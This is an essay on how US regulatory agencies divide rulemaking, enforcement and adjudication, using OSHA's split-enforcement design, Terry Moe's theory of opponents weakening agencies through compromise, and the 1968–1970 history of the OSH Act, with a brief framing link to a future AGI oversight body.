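# Agencies Weakened by Compromise: OSHA's Split Design and the Prospects for AGI Oversight

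## What a regulatory agency does and how its powers can be divided

A regulatory agency is a public body that a legislature sets up to control some private activity, such as selling medicines, flying aircraft or running a factory. The legislature usually passes a statute in broad terms and leaves the agency to work out the details and make people comply. How well an agency can do this depends on its budget, its staff and its structure, meaning what powers it holds, who runs it, where it sits in government and who can overrule it. In the United States, Congress generally sets this structure in the statute that creates the agency, and some of the members who bargain over the text would prefer to have no agency at all.

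Some political scientists argue that such opponents use the bargain to get an agency that works badly. Their standard example is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a Labor Department agency that writes and enforces workplace safety rules. A separate commission judges its cases. The argument is also relevant to proposals for a public body to oversee artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. A law creating that body would probably need votes from people who dislike the idea.

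### One hazard, from rule to judgment

Suppose an agency wants to protect warehouse workers from heat. It starts by writing a rule. Its doctors and engineers study the evidence on heat illness, publish a proposal, take comments from employers and unions, and issue a final text. The rule might require employers to provide water, shade and rest breaks above a certain temperature. It binds employers much as a statute would, so lawyers call this part of the agency's work legislative.

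Then the agency has to enforce the rule. An inspector visits a warehouse, takes readings, talks to the loaders and learns that nobody gets a break. If the agency decides to act, it issues a citation, a written charge that names the violation, usually proposes a penalty and sets a date for abatement (correcting the hazard). No agency can visit every workplace, so somebody also has to choose where the inspectors go. *Inspection Goals Removed from Trump Administration Heat Program* (2026) reported that OSHA revised its real heat program in April 2026 and dropped the inspection targets. Such a decision can change how much protection workers get even if the rules stay the same.

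The employer may formally contest the citation, and someone then has to judge the case. If the dispute is about a fact, such as whether the inspector's thermometer stood next to an oven, hearing witnesses will probably settle it. But the dispute may be about what the rule means, such as whether an air-conditioned van parked outside counts as shade, and then the answer will affect every other employer who uses a van this way. Whoever judges the case therefore makes a little policy as well, and this overlap between judging and making policy causes much of the trouble in dividing an agency's powers.

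### The unitary agency and the complaint against it

In a unitary agency, one head or board is responsible for writing the rules, enforcing them and judging the cases. This was the classic American arrangement. *Administrative Separation of Functions* (Mintz, 1998) lists its advantages as concentrated expertise, clear accountability, efficiency and coordinated policy. In the warehouse case, the people who decide whether a van counts as shade can ask the people who wrote the word "shade" what risk they had in mind. The public also knows who is responsible for the decision.

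The complaint is about fairness. An official who has spent months building a case against an employer will find it hard to judge that employer with an open mind, and may know things about the warehouse that no witness stated under oath. An appeal to a court does not fully solve the problem. According to *Deference Juries and Agency Fact Finding* (2023), the reviewing judge asks only whether substantial evidence supports the agency's findings, and no jury considers the case. Washington and Karukappadath (2024), in *Political Review of Agency Adjudication and Recommendations for Reform*, trace the problem to the agency's political leaders, who keep the final decision and so act like appeal judges in disputes over their own policies.

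This complaint did not come only from regulated businesses. President Franklin Roosevelt's own advisers on government organization made a version of it in the 1930s. In Teaching American History's *Excerpts from the President's Committee on Administrative Management*, they object that independent commissions made policy, for which they should answer to the president, while also judging cases, which they should do free of outside control.

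### Why the 1941 Committee kept judging inside the agency

One remedy was to move the judging to a different agency, which Mintz calls institutional separation. The Attorney General's Committee on Administrative Procedure, formed at Roosevelt's request, studied 27 agencies in detail and rejected the idea in its 1941 report. According to Mintz, the Committee expected that separate tribunals would multiply the number of agencies, cause friction between them and split responsibility for policy. It also thought the remedy was more drastic than the problem required. The Committee was worried about the psychological bias of someone who has argued one side, and an agency could deal with that by keeping such people away from the decision.

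Francis Biddle, the Attorney General and a member of the Committee, defended this view to the American Bar Association. *Administrative Procedure Legislation* (Biddle, 1941) argued that an agency is many people and that the employees who prosecute are ordinarily not the ones who decide. The United States also appoints the judges who hear its criminal prosecutions, he said, and nobody thinks the trials unfair for that reason. Biddle thought the slogan "judge, jury, prosecutor" distracted from a more ordinary defect. The examiners who heard the witnesses were often mediocre and had little say in the outcome, while review attorneys whom the parties never met did much of the deciding from a written record.

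Biddle had helped draft the majority's bill, so he was hardly neutral. But the Committee's three dissenters, who wanted tighter controls on agencies in other respects, did not propose a general external separation either, and their agreement on this point is stronger evidence than his speech. Horack (1941), in *Administrative Procedure*, a review of the report, also mentions friction in practice between the federal tax bureau and the separate board that heard tax appeals, and between the customs bureau and the customs court, though he allows that these cases may have been isolated.

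Mintz, drawing on the law professor Daniel Gifford, gives another reason, which went largely unstated. Agencies in 1941 made most of their policy by deciding cases, so an agency head who lost the power to decide cases would also have lost control over policy. Biddle's speech fits this reading, since he praises the slow growth of legal principles from case to case and asks why the Federal Trade Commission should have to define unfair competition in advance. The reason is weaker for an agency like OSHA, which works mainly through written rules, but it still has some force because of disputes like the one about the van.

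The Committee proposed "hearing commissioners" instead of separate tribunals. They would work inside each agency but with some protection from it. A new central office would appoint them to seven-year terms from the agency's nominees, and only that office could remove them, after formal charges. Their decisions would stand unless someone appealed or the agency head chose to review the case. Horack wrote that the Committee's long defense of the commissioners "smacks more of expediency than of conviction," and objected that they would depend on one body for their tenure and another for their salary.

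### The internal wall of 1946

Congress followed the Committee's general approach in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which still sets the default procedure for federal agencies. The Act separates the agency staff who judge cases from those who investigate and prosecute them. An independent official, now called an administrative law judge, presides over the hearing and can issue the first decision. Under the National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, this official may not take direction from investigators or prosecutors, and may not consult anyone about a disputed fact unless all the parties have notice and a chance to take part. Bremer (2023), in *Presidential Adjudication*, regards the rules that keep these officials impartial and competent as the Act's most central reform.

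The other restriction bars employees who investigate or prosecute a case from helping to decide it or advising those who do. But the Act exempts the heads of the agency. In Mintz's example, a member of the Federal Trade Commission may take part in an investigation and later vote on the same case. So the Act separates these roles among the staff but not at the top of the agency, which is where Washington and Karukappadath direct their complaint.

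In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court held that an agency does not violate due process merely by both investigating and judging a case. The Court let a Wisconsin medical board investigate a doctor and then judge the doctor's conduct. It presumed that the board's members were honest and required challengers to show that the risk of bias was intolerably high.

### Sending the cases to court

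Congress can also leave judging to the ordinary courts. The agency still inspects and decides whom to pursue, but it has to sue to get a penalty. Mintz notes that the government enforces most federal wage and hour law this way, and also the law against employment discrimination. Judging is then completely separate from the agency's other powers, because the judge belongs to a different branch of government. The defendant may also get a jury, and for some penalties now has a right to one. *Saving Agency Adjudication* recounts how the Supreme Court sided with the defendant on that point in *Jarkesy*, a 2024 case about penalties that the Securities and Exchange Commission had imposed through its own judges.

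Having federal judges decide an agency's cases is slower and loses some expertise. Horack observed in 1941 that a single agency often settled more claims in a year than the whole federal judiciary, and that court costs, lawyers' fees and delay put the courts out of reach for most people. Horack favored the agencies, and the comparison is old, but the reasoning still applies to a modest fine against a warehouse, because a full trial could easily cost both sides more than the fine. A federal judge may also see only one heat case in a career. It is also harder to tell who is accountable, since the agency answers for bringing the case but a judge with life tenure decides it.

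### A separate agency that only judges

The split-enforcement model lies between these arrangements. One agency writes and enforces the rules, and a separate agency judges the cases. The tribunal can specialize in a way that a court cannot, and its members and the prosecutors share no superior below the president. The drawback is that both agencies interpret the rules and may disagree about what they mean.

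Under deference, a court or tribunal accepts an agency's reasonable reading of a rule even when the court or tribunal would have read it differently. When a unitary agency decides that a van is not shade, a court has one official reading to defer to. Under split enforcement, it may have two, one from the agency that wrote the rule and one from the agency that judged the case.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on agency procedure, examined how the model worked in workplace and mine safety in *The Split-Enforcement Model for Agency Adjudication* (1986). It took no position on whether the model was better than a unitary agency, and said it could not tell which was fairer because fairness is "an unquantifiable and subjective value." It did find unnecessary conflict between OSHA and its commission, and confusion in the courts, because Congress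 had never specified which of the two should settle questions of law and policy. The later mine safety statute largely avoided these conflicts, which suggests that much of the trouble came from careless or deliberately vague drafting and could have been avoided without giving up the split.

A separate tribunal can also stop working while the rest of the system carries on. A commission needs a quorum, a minimum number of members, to decide anything. OSHA's commission has three seats and a quorum of two. It had no members after April 2025, and the one commissioner the Senate confirmed that October could not decide cases alone, as National Law Review's *Jonathan Snare Confirmed to OSHRC* (2025) explained. The president and the Senate can therefore disable the last stage of judging by leaving seats empty.

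The independence of such a tribunal traditionally rested on removal protection, which lets the president dismiss an official only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down this protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission and overruled the 1935 precedent behind it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of commissions now probably serve at the president's pleasure, and that the position of administrative law judges is uncertain. The Court treated judging cases inside an agency as an exercise of executive power, so members of a commission that only judges cases may not be protected either. If a president can dismiss both the chief prosecutor and the tribunal's members, separating their offices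 still helps protect employers from an overzealous prosecutor, but it does much less to protect them from presidential pressure.

### OSHA and the Review Commission

Congress chose split enforcement for workplace safety in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (the OSH Act). OSHA writes the standards, inspects workplaces and issues citations. If an employer contests a citation, the case goes to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (the Review Commission). One of its administrative law judges holds the hearing, and its three members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, may review the judge's decision. The Review Commission's website calls it "completely independent" of both OSHA and the Labor Department. Mintz, a senior Labor Department lawyer for workplace safety from 1970 to 1982, calls the arrangement unprecedented, though Congress had already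 separated prosecution from judging within the National Labor Relations Board in 1947.

Neither the Constitution nor the Administrative Procedure Act required this design, and the 1941 Committee had advised against making it the general rule. Senator Jacob Javits, its main sponsor, defended it as closer to "traditional notions of due process" than a unitary agency. Mintz also describes it as a compromise between sharply opposed camps. Such compromises are common, and Carrigan and Poole (2015) observe in *Structuring Regulators*, a survey of research on agency design, that the people who decide an agency's structure may care little about how it will carry out its policies. The design alone cannot show whether the division of 1970 was meant to be fair to employers, to disable OSHA, or both, because an employer who wanted an impartial hearing and one who wanted a weak regulator could both have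 asked for the same commission.

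## Why bargaining with opponents can produce a weak agency

Terry Moe, a political scientist at Stanford University, gave the best-known account of how a legislature can create an agency and weaken it in the same statute. In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (Moe, 1989), his chapter in Chubb and Peterson's *Can the Government Govern?* (1989), he argues that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." Even hardworking, knowledgeable officials may fail because the people who decided on the agency's structure had other aims than making it work. Moe calls these decisions structural choice.

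*The Politics of Structural Choice* (Moe, 1990) extends the argument into a general theory of public bureaucracy. *Political Institutions: The Neglected Side of the Story* (Moe, 1990) uses it to criticize other scholars who study government with the tools of economics. In Moe's view, these scholars saw institutions mainly as arrangements that help people cooperate, and neglected that a law also lets some people force others to accept outcomes they would never agree to.

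### What each participant wants from the structure

Moe begins with interest groups because he thinks politicians mostly supply the structures that organized groups ask for. Suppose a coalition of unions wants a new agency to deal with heat in warehouses and, for now, nobody opposes it. The unions know less about heat illness than the agency's doctors and inspectors will, so they cannot specify the right action for every warehouse in advance or easily tell afterwards whether the staff did their best. Their best option is to hire professionals, whose training makes their conduct fairly predictable, and give them a reasonable amount of autonomy.

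The theory measures real agencies against this imaginary one. An agency counts as weak if its structure departs from what its supporters would have chosen if they had no opponents to fear or compromise with. This standard is partisan, and an employer might say that the unions' ideal agency would fine people too readily and that a slower one would serve the public better. Moe's argument explains why agencies fall short of their supporters' design, but not whether this harms the public.

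Moe expects few legislators to use their power to supervise the agency closely. Serious oversight takes time and is hard to do well, and a legislator who keeps control of an agency will face pressure from both unions and employers every time it acts. Legislators prefer what Moe calls "particularized control", such as the ability to help one factory owner who thinks an inspector has been unreasonable. They tend to follow the interest groups on the agency's general design.

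The public holds presidents responsible for how the whole government performs, so they are harder for a single group to sway, and they want a coherent bureaucracy that takes direction from the center. This makes the president the participant most interested in effective government. But an agency that takes direction from this president will also take direction from the next one, so its supporters may not want presidential control.

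Once the agency exists, its career officials have jobs and programs to protect, and Moe expects them to seek some security from politicians on all sides. This is probably the least settled part of the theory. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011), a survey of the research, reports a general consensus that nobody knows what the typical official is trying to maximize. Some models assume larger budgets, others power, autonomy or leisure. Officials do not always seek more authority. Gersen mentions the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which insisted before the Supreme Court that it had no power to regulate greenhouse gases.

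### Supporters who tie the agency's hands

The unions that win a law this year may face a hostile president and Congress in five years, who will inherit the agency's powers. Moe calls this political uncertainty. Supporters respond by making the agency hard for anyone to control, including themselves. They can write its duties into the statute in great detail, limit the number of political appointees, oppose oversight provisions and place the agency somewhere safe in the government. They can also make its decisions more like a court's, so that politicians find it harder to interfere.

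Such protection also prevents friendly administrations from strengthening the rules. If the statute says that rest breaks begin at 90 degrees Fahrenheit, a hostile administration cannot raise the threshold to 100, but a friendly one cannot lower it to 85 either, even after doctors find that workers are collapsing at 87. Supporters accept this rigidity because they fear hostile changes more, and they end up with designs that, as Moe puts it, they would never favor "on technical grounds alone." An agency can therefore be weak even if its opponents never sabotage it.

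Removal protection, another defense of this kind, has become much less reliable since *Trump v. Slaughter*. Supporters of a new agency now have more reason to rely on detailed statutory text, the most rigid protection available.

### What opponents ask for, and how it slows the agency

When an agency is created through political compromise, its weakness comes from opponents who want it to be weak. Opponents who cannot stop the bill can still bargain over its terms, and Moe thinks they do so to cripple the agency. Yet most of the demands he lists are ordinary legal safeguards: appeals, chances to delay, a right to take part in decisions, proof of costs and benefits, and access for politicians. The heat agency is the clearest example of how these safeguards slow an agency.

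An employer with a right of appeal can make the agency prove a violation to a tribunal and then defend the ruling in court. Inspectors have less time to visit other workplaces while they prepare to testify. If the employer doesn't have to correct the hazard during the appeal, appealing can save money even when the appeal has no chance of succeeding. For example, an employer who would have to spend $50,000 a year on cooling and rest breaks saves money by paying a lawyer $20,000 to delay the requirement for a year, as long as the fine is small. The agency may then settle for small penalties or avoid employers who are known to fight.

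Opponents can also delay each rule through waiting periods, extra stages of review or a second round of public comment. During the delay, the loaders keep working in the heat. An election may also come before the rule is final, and a new administration can drop a rule that is still a draft.

Employers with a right to take part in writing a rule may submit evidence and arguments. The agency has to answer them, because a court may later strike down a rule that ignored a serious objection. A trade association can easily produce more objections than a small staff can answer in a year. Workers have the same legal right, but few have the time or money to use it.

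Moe also expects opponents to demand "objective" assessments of what a decision will do. In practice this often means weighing costs against benefits. Employers can document what fans and rest breaks cost. The benefits are mostly prevented illnesses, which the agency has to estimate from incomplete medical records, and opponents can attack each assumption in the estimate. But these assessments can also expose a rule that would cost too much for what it achieves, so supporters find it awkward to argue against them.

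Finally, opponents want politicians to be able to influence the agency through appointments and control over personnel. A new head who dislikes the heat rule can undermine it without repealing it, by leaving inspectors' jobs vacant. This demand conflicts directly with the supporters' wish to insulate the agency from politics, but a bargain can easily grant part of each. The agency then has rules that nobody may adapt and leaders who change with every election. Moe found both kinds of damage in OSHA, some caused by labor and some by business.

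### The president's added layer

Presidents then add to the structure Congress has enacted. They may require a White House office to review major rules, or put more of their own people between the agency's head and its career staff. According to Moe, they usually do this to bring the agency into line with their wider program, and a president who supports worker safety has as much reason to do it as one who opposes it. The agency must then clear its decisions with the White House as well as satisfy the courts, its statute and the congressional committees. Moe and Wilson (1994), in *Presidents and the Politics of Structure*, later gave the presidency a larger place in the theory, as a powerful institution in its own right.

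### Why supporters accept a crippled agency

A small calculation shows when it makes sense for unions to back a law that their opponents have damaged on purpose. The numbers are hypothetical.

Say that a full-strength agency is worth 10 to its supporters, that an agency at half strength is worth 5, and that having no agency is worth 0. The pivotal legislator, meaning the one whose vote decides whether the bill passes, will accept at most 60% strength. The supporters can therefore have an agency worth 6 now. Or they can let the bill die and wait for a better Congress. With probability p that Congress arrives and passes an agency at 90% strength, worth 9. Otherwise they get nothing. Waiting is then worth 9p on average, and they should settle if

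6 > 9p, which means p < 2/3.

A coalition that thinks it has an even chance of winning a much better law should still take the weak one, because half of 9 is 4.5, which is less than the weak law's 6. This calculation leaves out the workers who fall ill while the coalition waits. If waiting uses up a fifth of the period in which the agency would have been useful, the expected value of holding out drops from 9p to 7.2p, where p is the chance of winning the better law, and the coalition should settle if p is below 5/6.

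Veto points, the places in the lawmaking process where somebody can block a bill, also favor a weak agency. Today, the supporters can get only what the least willing participant will accept. If the House would accept 80% strength, the president 70% and the Senate 60%, the law comes out at 60%. Veto points also make a better law less likely later. Suppose that after the next election the House, the Senate and the president are each 80% likely to favor the strong version, and that these chances are independent. Then p, the chance that all three favor it, is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and the supporters should settle. If only one chamber mattered, p would be 0.8 and they should wait. Real election results are not independent, because one party often wins all three together, so the true figure would lie between 0.51 and 0.8. Still, each extra body with a veto makes waiting less attractive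 compared with accepting a weak agency now.

The supporters may hope to take 60% now and repair the agency later. Let u be the chance that a better Congress, if it comes, manages to raise the existing agency to 90%. Settling is then worth 6 + 3pu, and the supporters should settle if p is below 2/(3 − u). This threshold is two thirds if repair is impossible and rises to 1 if repair is certain, in which case they should always settle. But a law that is easy to strengthen is usually also easy to repeal. If a bad Congress has the same chance u of abolishing the agency, settling is worth 6 + 3pu − 6(1 − p)u, and the threshold returns to two thirds for any u below 1.

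| Assumption | Supporters should settle if p is below |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 0.67 |
| Waiting uses up a fifth of the agency's useful period | 0.83 |
| Even chance of later repair, no risk of abolition | 0.80 |
| Even chance of repair under friends and of abolition under enemies | 0.67 |

Moe thinks that the choices made when an agency is set up usually last far longer than later ones. *Power and Political Institutions* (Moe, 2005) argues that creating an agency takes a strong coalition, but a much weaker one can protect it afterwards, because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. This also makes the agency's defects hard to remove, since its opponents can keep a clause that cripples it by controlling a single veto point, even without a majority.

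This makes overconfidence about repair dangerous. Supporters who put p at 0.75 and are sure they can fix the agency later value the deal at 8.25 and waiting at 6.75, so they settle. If repair turns out to be impossible, they have an agency worth 6 and would have done better to wait.

Gersen points out, however, that governments often terminate or restructure agencies. *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2019) lists some that disappeared, including the Bureau of Mines and the Office of Technology Assessment, and notes that the United States Information Agency lost its separate identity in 1999, when the State Department absorbed its functions. These cases are better evidence that agencies can end than that they can be repaired, since closing an agency is different from giving it better procedures.

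### Why opponents would agree

The same arithmetic raises a difficulty for the theory. Suppose opponents lose exactly what supporters gain from the agency. Opponents then lose 6 under the deal and an average of 9p by waiting, so they prefer the deal only if p is above two thirds, which is also when supporters would rather wait. If both sides make the same forecast and care only about average outcomes, they will never agree.

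This deadlock might break because both sides fear their worst outcome and will make concessions to avoid it, or because each is too pessimistic about the next election. The pivotal legislator may also be a moderate who likes the idea of the agency but worries about its powers, rather than an opponent. This matters for judging motives, because a moderate may ask for an appeals tribunal in good faith.

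Political scientist Lloyd Gruber, whose work on international institutions Moe discusses in the 2005 article, offers another explanation. Gruber argued that countries sometimes join an institution even though they expect to be worse off than before it existed, because other countries have already made it impossible to keep things as they were. In his account, Mexico would have preferred no North American trade agreement but joined once the United States and Canada were determined to go ahead. Employers who believe some safety law is coming anyway are in a similar position. They may support an agency they dislike and put their effort into shaping its structure.

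Formal theorists have mostly studied the supporters' side of the problem. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* models politics as an indefinitely repeated game and, unlike Moe, allows the degree of electoral uncertainty to vary. It derives conditions under which reciprocity keeps policy stable even though power changes hands. By this logic, parties that expect to alternate in office might spare each other's agencies and have less need to restrict their own.

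Foster and Warren (2024), in *From classical to progressive liberalism*, model a different bargain, in which the agency form reassured a nervous ally and the agency didn't have to be weakened. Well-educated urban liberals in the late 19th century opposed business regulation because they feared working-class radicalism. By the 1910s they supported it, provided that it ran through expert agencies.

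Neither model includes opponents who bargain to reduce an agency's capacity. Gersen groups the modern literature under four themes, which include political uncertainty but not political compromise. The sabotage part of Moe's theory seems to rest mainly on verbal argument and case studies. It may still be right, but the conditions under which it should hold are less exact than they look.

### The rival view: structure serves the coalition that passed the law

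Matthew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast offered a more favorable explanation of the same procedures in 1987, and *The Politics of Structural Choice* argues against it. According to Shapiro's summary in *The Revenge of the Enacting Coalition*, their idea is that Congress makes an agency follow certain procedures so that it will probably keep to the bargain and decide as the "enacting coalition", the people who passed the law, would have wanted.

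McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), explain why Congress cannot rely on correcting an agency after it strays. Their argument uses a two-dimensional diagram, but one dimension is enough to show the problem. Suppose that on a scale of strictness the Senate wants 60, the president 75 and the House 90, and that they agree on a law at 70. The agency then enforces it at 80. The Senate wants to return to 70, but the House prefers 80 and blocks the correction. If the agency had slipped to 65 instead, the Senate would have blocked it. If the agency went as far as 95, all three would agree to rein it in, but the House would accept nothing below 85, so they still could not restore the original 70.

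All three therefore gain by binding the agency beforehand. They can settle who takes part in its decisions, what evidence it must consider and who may challenge it. This also saves legislators work, because the groups the law is meant to help will complain when the agency strays. The main example in McCubbins and colleagues is the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act, in which Congress replaced the EPA's informal rulemaking with a more demanding process that required a fuller written record and a clearer statement of the reasons for each decision.

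The disagreement with Moe is partly about what "cooperative" means. Opponents who trade their votes for an appeals procedure have joined the enacting coalition, and the procedure serves them. Moe concedes in 2005 that one can call an agency a cooperative arrangement if one counts only the people who made the deal. He prefers to count everyone who has to live under the law, and complains that McCubbins, Noll and Weingast "make nothing of" the losers.

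But the two theories also predict different kinds of law. Legislators who want 60% of what the unions want could write a modest heat rule and give it to a capable agency, or they could promise every worker a safe workplace and give the job to an agency that cannot deliver it. The theory of McCubbins, Noll and Weingast fits the modest rule better, since the procedures they describe are meant to secure the agreed policy. Moe's theory fits the grand promise, and it suggests that politicians might like such a law because they can take credit with workers for the promise while employers, who read the procedural sections, get what they care about. Gersen includes winning credit and avoiding blame among the things legislators may want from an agency's design.

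In the 1989 chapter, the winners usually compromise with people who want to cripple the agency, while in the 2005 article they impose the institutions they want on the losers. These accounts can both be right if winners compromise when they need the losers' votes. A coalition with a safe majority at every veto point has no reason to accept a crippling clause from its opponents. If such coalitions accept these clauses as often as weaker coalitions do, political compromise cannot be the cause of the clauses.

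### Telling sabotage from a sincere wish for fairness

A clause that slows an agency may have an honest purpose. If critics treat every hearing as sabotage, no case can count against the theory that opponents use procedure to weaken agencies. McCubbins and colleagues note that legislators also debate fairness and individual rights when they choose procedures. *Political Origins of APA* (2015) describes how the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 gave people clearer rights against agencies, especially in enforcement, and also began a body of law that favors the status quo.

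Moe's own lists make the problem worse because both sides can want the same clause. According to the 1989 chapter, supporters may want court-like procedures to keep politicians out, and opponents may want them to slow the agency down. Other legislators may want them simply because they think a prosecutor should not also be the judge.

The clause alone is therefore weak evidence of sabotage. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of sincere legislators and 60% of saboteurs would ask for a separate tribunal. If you thought a certain senator equally likely to be either, a request for one should raise your estimate of sabotage only to about 55%. Now suppose that 10% of sincere legislators and 60% of saboteurs would refuse a reasonable deadline for the tribunal's decisions. A refusal would raise the same estimate from 50% to about 86%. Behavior that differs more between the two groups is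 better evidence of motive.

The best evidence of opponents' motives is probably how they respond to an alternative that is just as fair and does less damage. The 1941 Committee intended its hearing commissioners as such an alternative, with some protection from the agency while policy stayed in one place. Someone who worries only about biased judges should at least consider that offer. They should also consider a provision specifying which body settles the meaning of a rule, because an innocent employer loses nothing by it. A legislator might still reject the hearing commissioners out of honest doubt that any separation within an agency will last, so one refusal proves little. It is harder for that doubt to explain refusing every repair, including those that have nothing to do with bias.

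The choice of who gets the new rights can also suggest why legislators want them. If an employer may appeal a citation but an injured loader may not challenge a decision to drop the case, the procedure protects only the employer. Some of this has a respectable reason, because legal tradition gives more protection to people the government wants to punish. Comparing the same legislators' votes on agencies they like is more revealing. A senator who wants a separate tribunal for employers accused of safety violations, but sees no need for one when an agency penalizes unions or welfare claimants, probably cares about something other than impartial judging.

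Funding is another sign of whether a provision was meant to weaken the agency. Hearings need judges and clerks, and without a budget for them, a right to a hearing mostly creates delay. Later conduct is also evidence, because once a defect is obvious, sincere sponsors should be willing to fix it and opponents who wanted it should defend it. But supporters sometimes defend an awkward clause because it protects the agency from a hostile president, and in those cases political uncertainty explains the clause better than sabotage does.

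It would count against Moe's account of compromise if crippling clauses were as common in laws that passed easily as in laws that passed narrowly, or if supporters wrote the clauses while their majority was secure. It would also count against his account if opponents accepted quick, well-funded hearings when offered them, or if agencies with these clauses worked as well as similar agencies without them. In that last case, opponents may have wanted to cripple the agency but failed.

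In many real bargains, people will support the same clause for different reasons. A trade association's lawyers may draft it to cause delay, and a moderate senator may vote for it because it seems fair, though both understand the text. Moe's theory can still hold in that case, because the lawyers needed only the senator's vote, whatever the reason for it. The theory would be harder to defend if the senator had insisted on the clause and the trade association had not cared.

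## The bargain that produced OSHA, 1968 to 1970

The fight over a federal workplace safety law lasted three years, and for most of that time the two sides argued about which officials would hold which powers. MacLaury (1981), the Labor Department's historian, traces the bills and votes in *The Job Safety Law of 1970*. Charles Noble's *Liberalism at Work* has more on the private negotiations, and Noble thought even the unions had asked for too little. The two accounts differ on who would have judged cases under the early bills. Mintz is probably more reliable on that point because he cites the bills themselves.

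### Johnson's bill, 1968

In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson's aides were looking for new reforms that would cost the government little. Safety regulation suited them, since employers would bear most of the expense. The Labor Department and the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) disagreed over which should run the program. In 1967 the Bureau of the Budget chose the Labor Department, which the unions preferred.

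The bill that Johnson sent to Congress in January 1968 put the whole program in the Labor Department. The Secretary of Labor would write safety standards for about 50 million workers and enforce them. Inspectors would be able to enter a workplace without warning. Employers would have a general duty to keep workplaces "safe and healthful", and violators would face fines, jail or the loss of government contracts.

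Johnson's bill comes close to Moe's yardstick, the agency that supporters would design if they had no opponents, because it did not divide the main powers. But it was a rough draft that, according to Noble, gave workers no rights in enforcement and hardly explained how the Secretary would write standards. White House officials had also done more of the designing than the unions, the reverse of what Moe's theory implies. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, did not make workplace safety its first priority until 1970, when some law was certain to pass.

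The U.S. Chamber of Commerce led the opposition. It warned of a labor "czar" with life-and-death powers over industry, and predicted in its magazine that former welfare clients would come back as inspectors to take revenge on American capitalism. In private meetings in 1967, however, a group of large companies that included Kodak, Du Pont and General Electric had accepted federal regulation in principle, provided that the program was kept out of the Labor Department, which they saw as labor's ally. The unions and the administration rejected that condition.

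Johnson's bill never came to a vote. He had decided not to run again, and the war and unrest in the cities took up most of Congress's attention. The Labor Department may also have hurt its case with a booklet called "On the Job Slaughter". Many of its gory photographs turned out to be 20 to 30 years old, and industry accused the department of deception.

### Nixon's independent board, 1969

The Democrats planned to bring their bill back and seemed to have the votes, and Richard Nixon hoped to win over blue-collar workers. In August 1969 he proposed his own bill, under which a five-member board, independent of the Labor Department, would set safety standards. The Labor Department would only inspect workplaces, and HEW would do the research. MacLaury and Mintz say the board would also have judged cases, while Noble says the courts would have done so.

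The bill was milder than Johnson's in other ways. It penalized only willful, flagrant violations, exempted small employers and would not take effect for three years. It also replaced the general duty with a duty to follow the board's standards, so an employer could not be at fault for a hazard those standards did not yet cover.

The Chamber of Commerce then changed sides and endorsed the bill. MacLaury says it did so mainly because of the independent board, but also because the administration had listened to industry while drafting the bill and business had come to think some law was inevitable. This fits Gruber's account of reluctant joiners.

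Noble infers that the board was attractive because most health and safety professionals sympathized with employers, so a board of them would probably write mild standards, and because dividing authority among several agencies would slow enforcement. A March 1969 memo supports part of this. In it, Commerce Secretary Maurice Stans reported that employers wanted federal standards limited to those that private groups had developed, with a compulsory economic review to control costs. The Labor Department, which was drafting Nixon's bill, declined to go that far.

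Nixon's bill also helps in judging the employers' fairness argument. If MacLaury and Mintz are right, the same board would have written the rules and judged the cases. The bill would have separated prosecution from judging, which answers the oldest complaint against unitary agencies, but it would still have given one body a good deal of power. The Chamber could accept this as long as that body was not the Labor Department.

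### Two compromises that nearly worked

The administration then tried to split the coalition behind the Democratic bill. Its second proposal kept the independent board but gave workers more rights to information and added health research. It became known as the Steiger substitute, after Representative William Steiger, a Wisconsin Republican. AFL-CIO officials helped draft it and recommended it. Andrew Biemiller, the federation's chief lobbyist, argued that anything stronger would fail on the House floor, where southern Democrats and Republicans could outvote labor's supporters. The chairmen of the House committee and subcommittee, both old allies of the unions, agreed.

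John Sheehan, the lobbyist for the Steelworkers union, opposed the deal, and according to Noble, only his opposition kept the committee's Democrats from taking it. Biemiller and Sheehan faced the choice between settling and holding out that Moe's theory describes, and they disagreed mainly about the odds of passing the stronger bill. Biemiller was right about the House floor, but Sheehan was counting on the Senate and the conference committee to rescue that bill.

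The third proposal was meant to win over the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and his allies. The board would set and enforce standards, but workers would get much broader rights to take part in enforcement. Nader was willing to give up the Labor Department in return for what he called "some of the most ingenious self-enforcing provisions in any regulatory law." The Steelworkers refused again, and the proposal failed in committee.

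To win votes for the board, House Republicans had accepted rights for workers to join inspections, see information about citations and contest some of the agency's actions. Congress later dropped the board, which employers had wanted, but kept the rights, a result the Republicans had not intended.

### Dominick, the committee and Javits

The House labor committee had approved the Democratic bill by July 1970, when it published its report, *Occupational safety and health act* (1970), with dissenting views attached. Opponents delayed the floor debates in both chambers until after the November elections, while the Chamber of Commerce campaigned against the bill in the districts.

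In the Senate, Peter Dominick, a Colorado Republican, opposed the committee's version because it would have let the Secretary of Labor write the standards, inspect workplaces, prosecute employers and judge the cases. He said such "concentration of power gives rise to a great potential for abuse." Business groups compared their alternative to the three branches of the federal government, with a board to legislate, the Labor Department to execute and a commission to judge.

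The Senate committee had answered both halves of this argument in its report, which Mintz quotes. The committee thought the official who writes a rule should also have to enforce it and see that it works in daily use. On judging, it replied that the Administrative Procedure Act already kept prosecutors and judges apart inside a department, and that most other regulatory programs met due process requirements this way. Muskie (1970), a senator from Maine, added the political objection in the *Congressional Record* that independent boards had been "cumbersome, inefficient, and overly responsive to business pressures."

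Muskie also put into the record a letter from scientists, environmentalists and former officials, including Johnson's Secretary of Labor. They praised the Democratic bills for avoiding the "administrative fragmentation" of the alternatives. The law's supporters therefore knew before it passed that dividing the program could weaken it.

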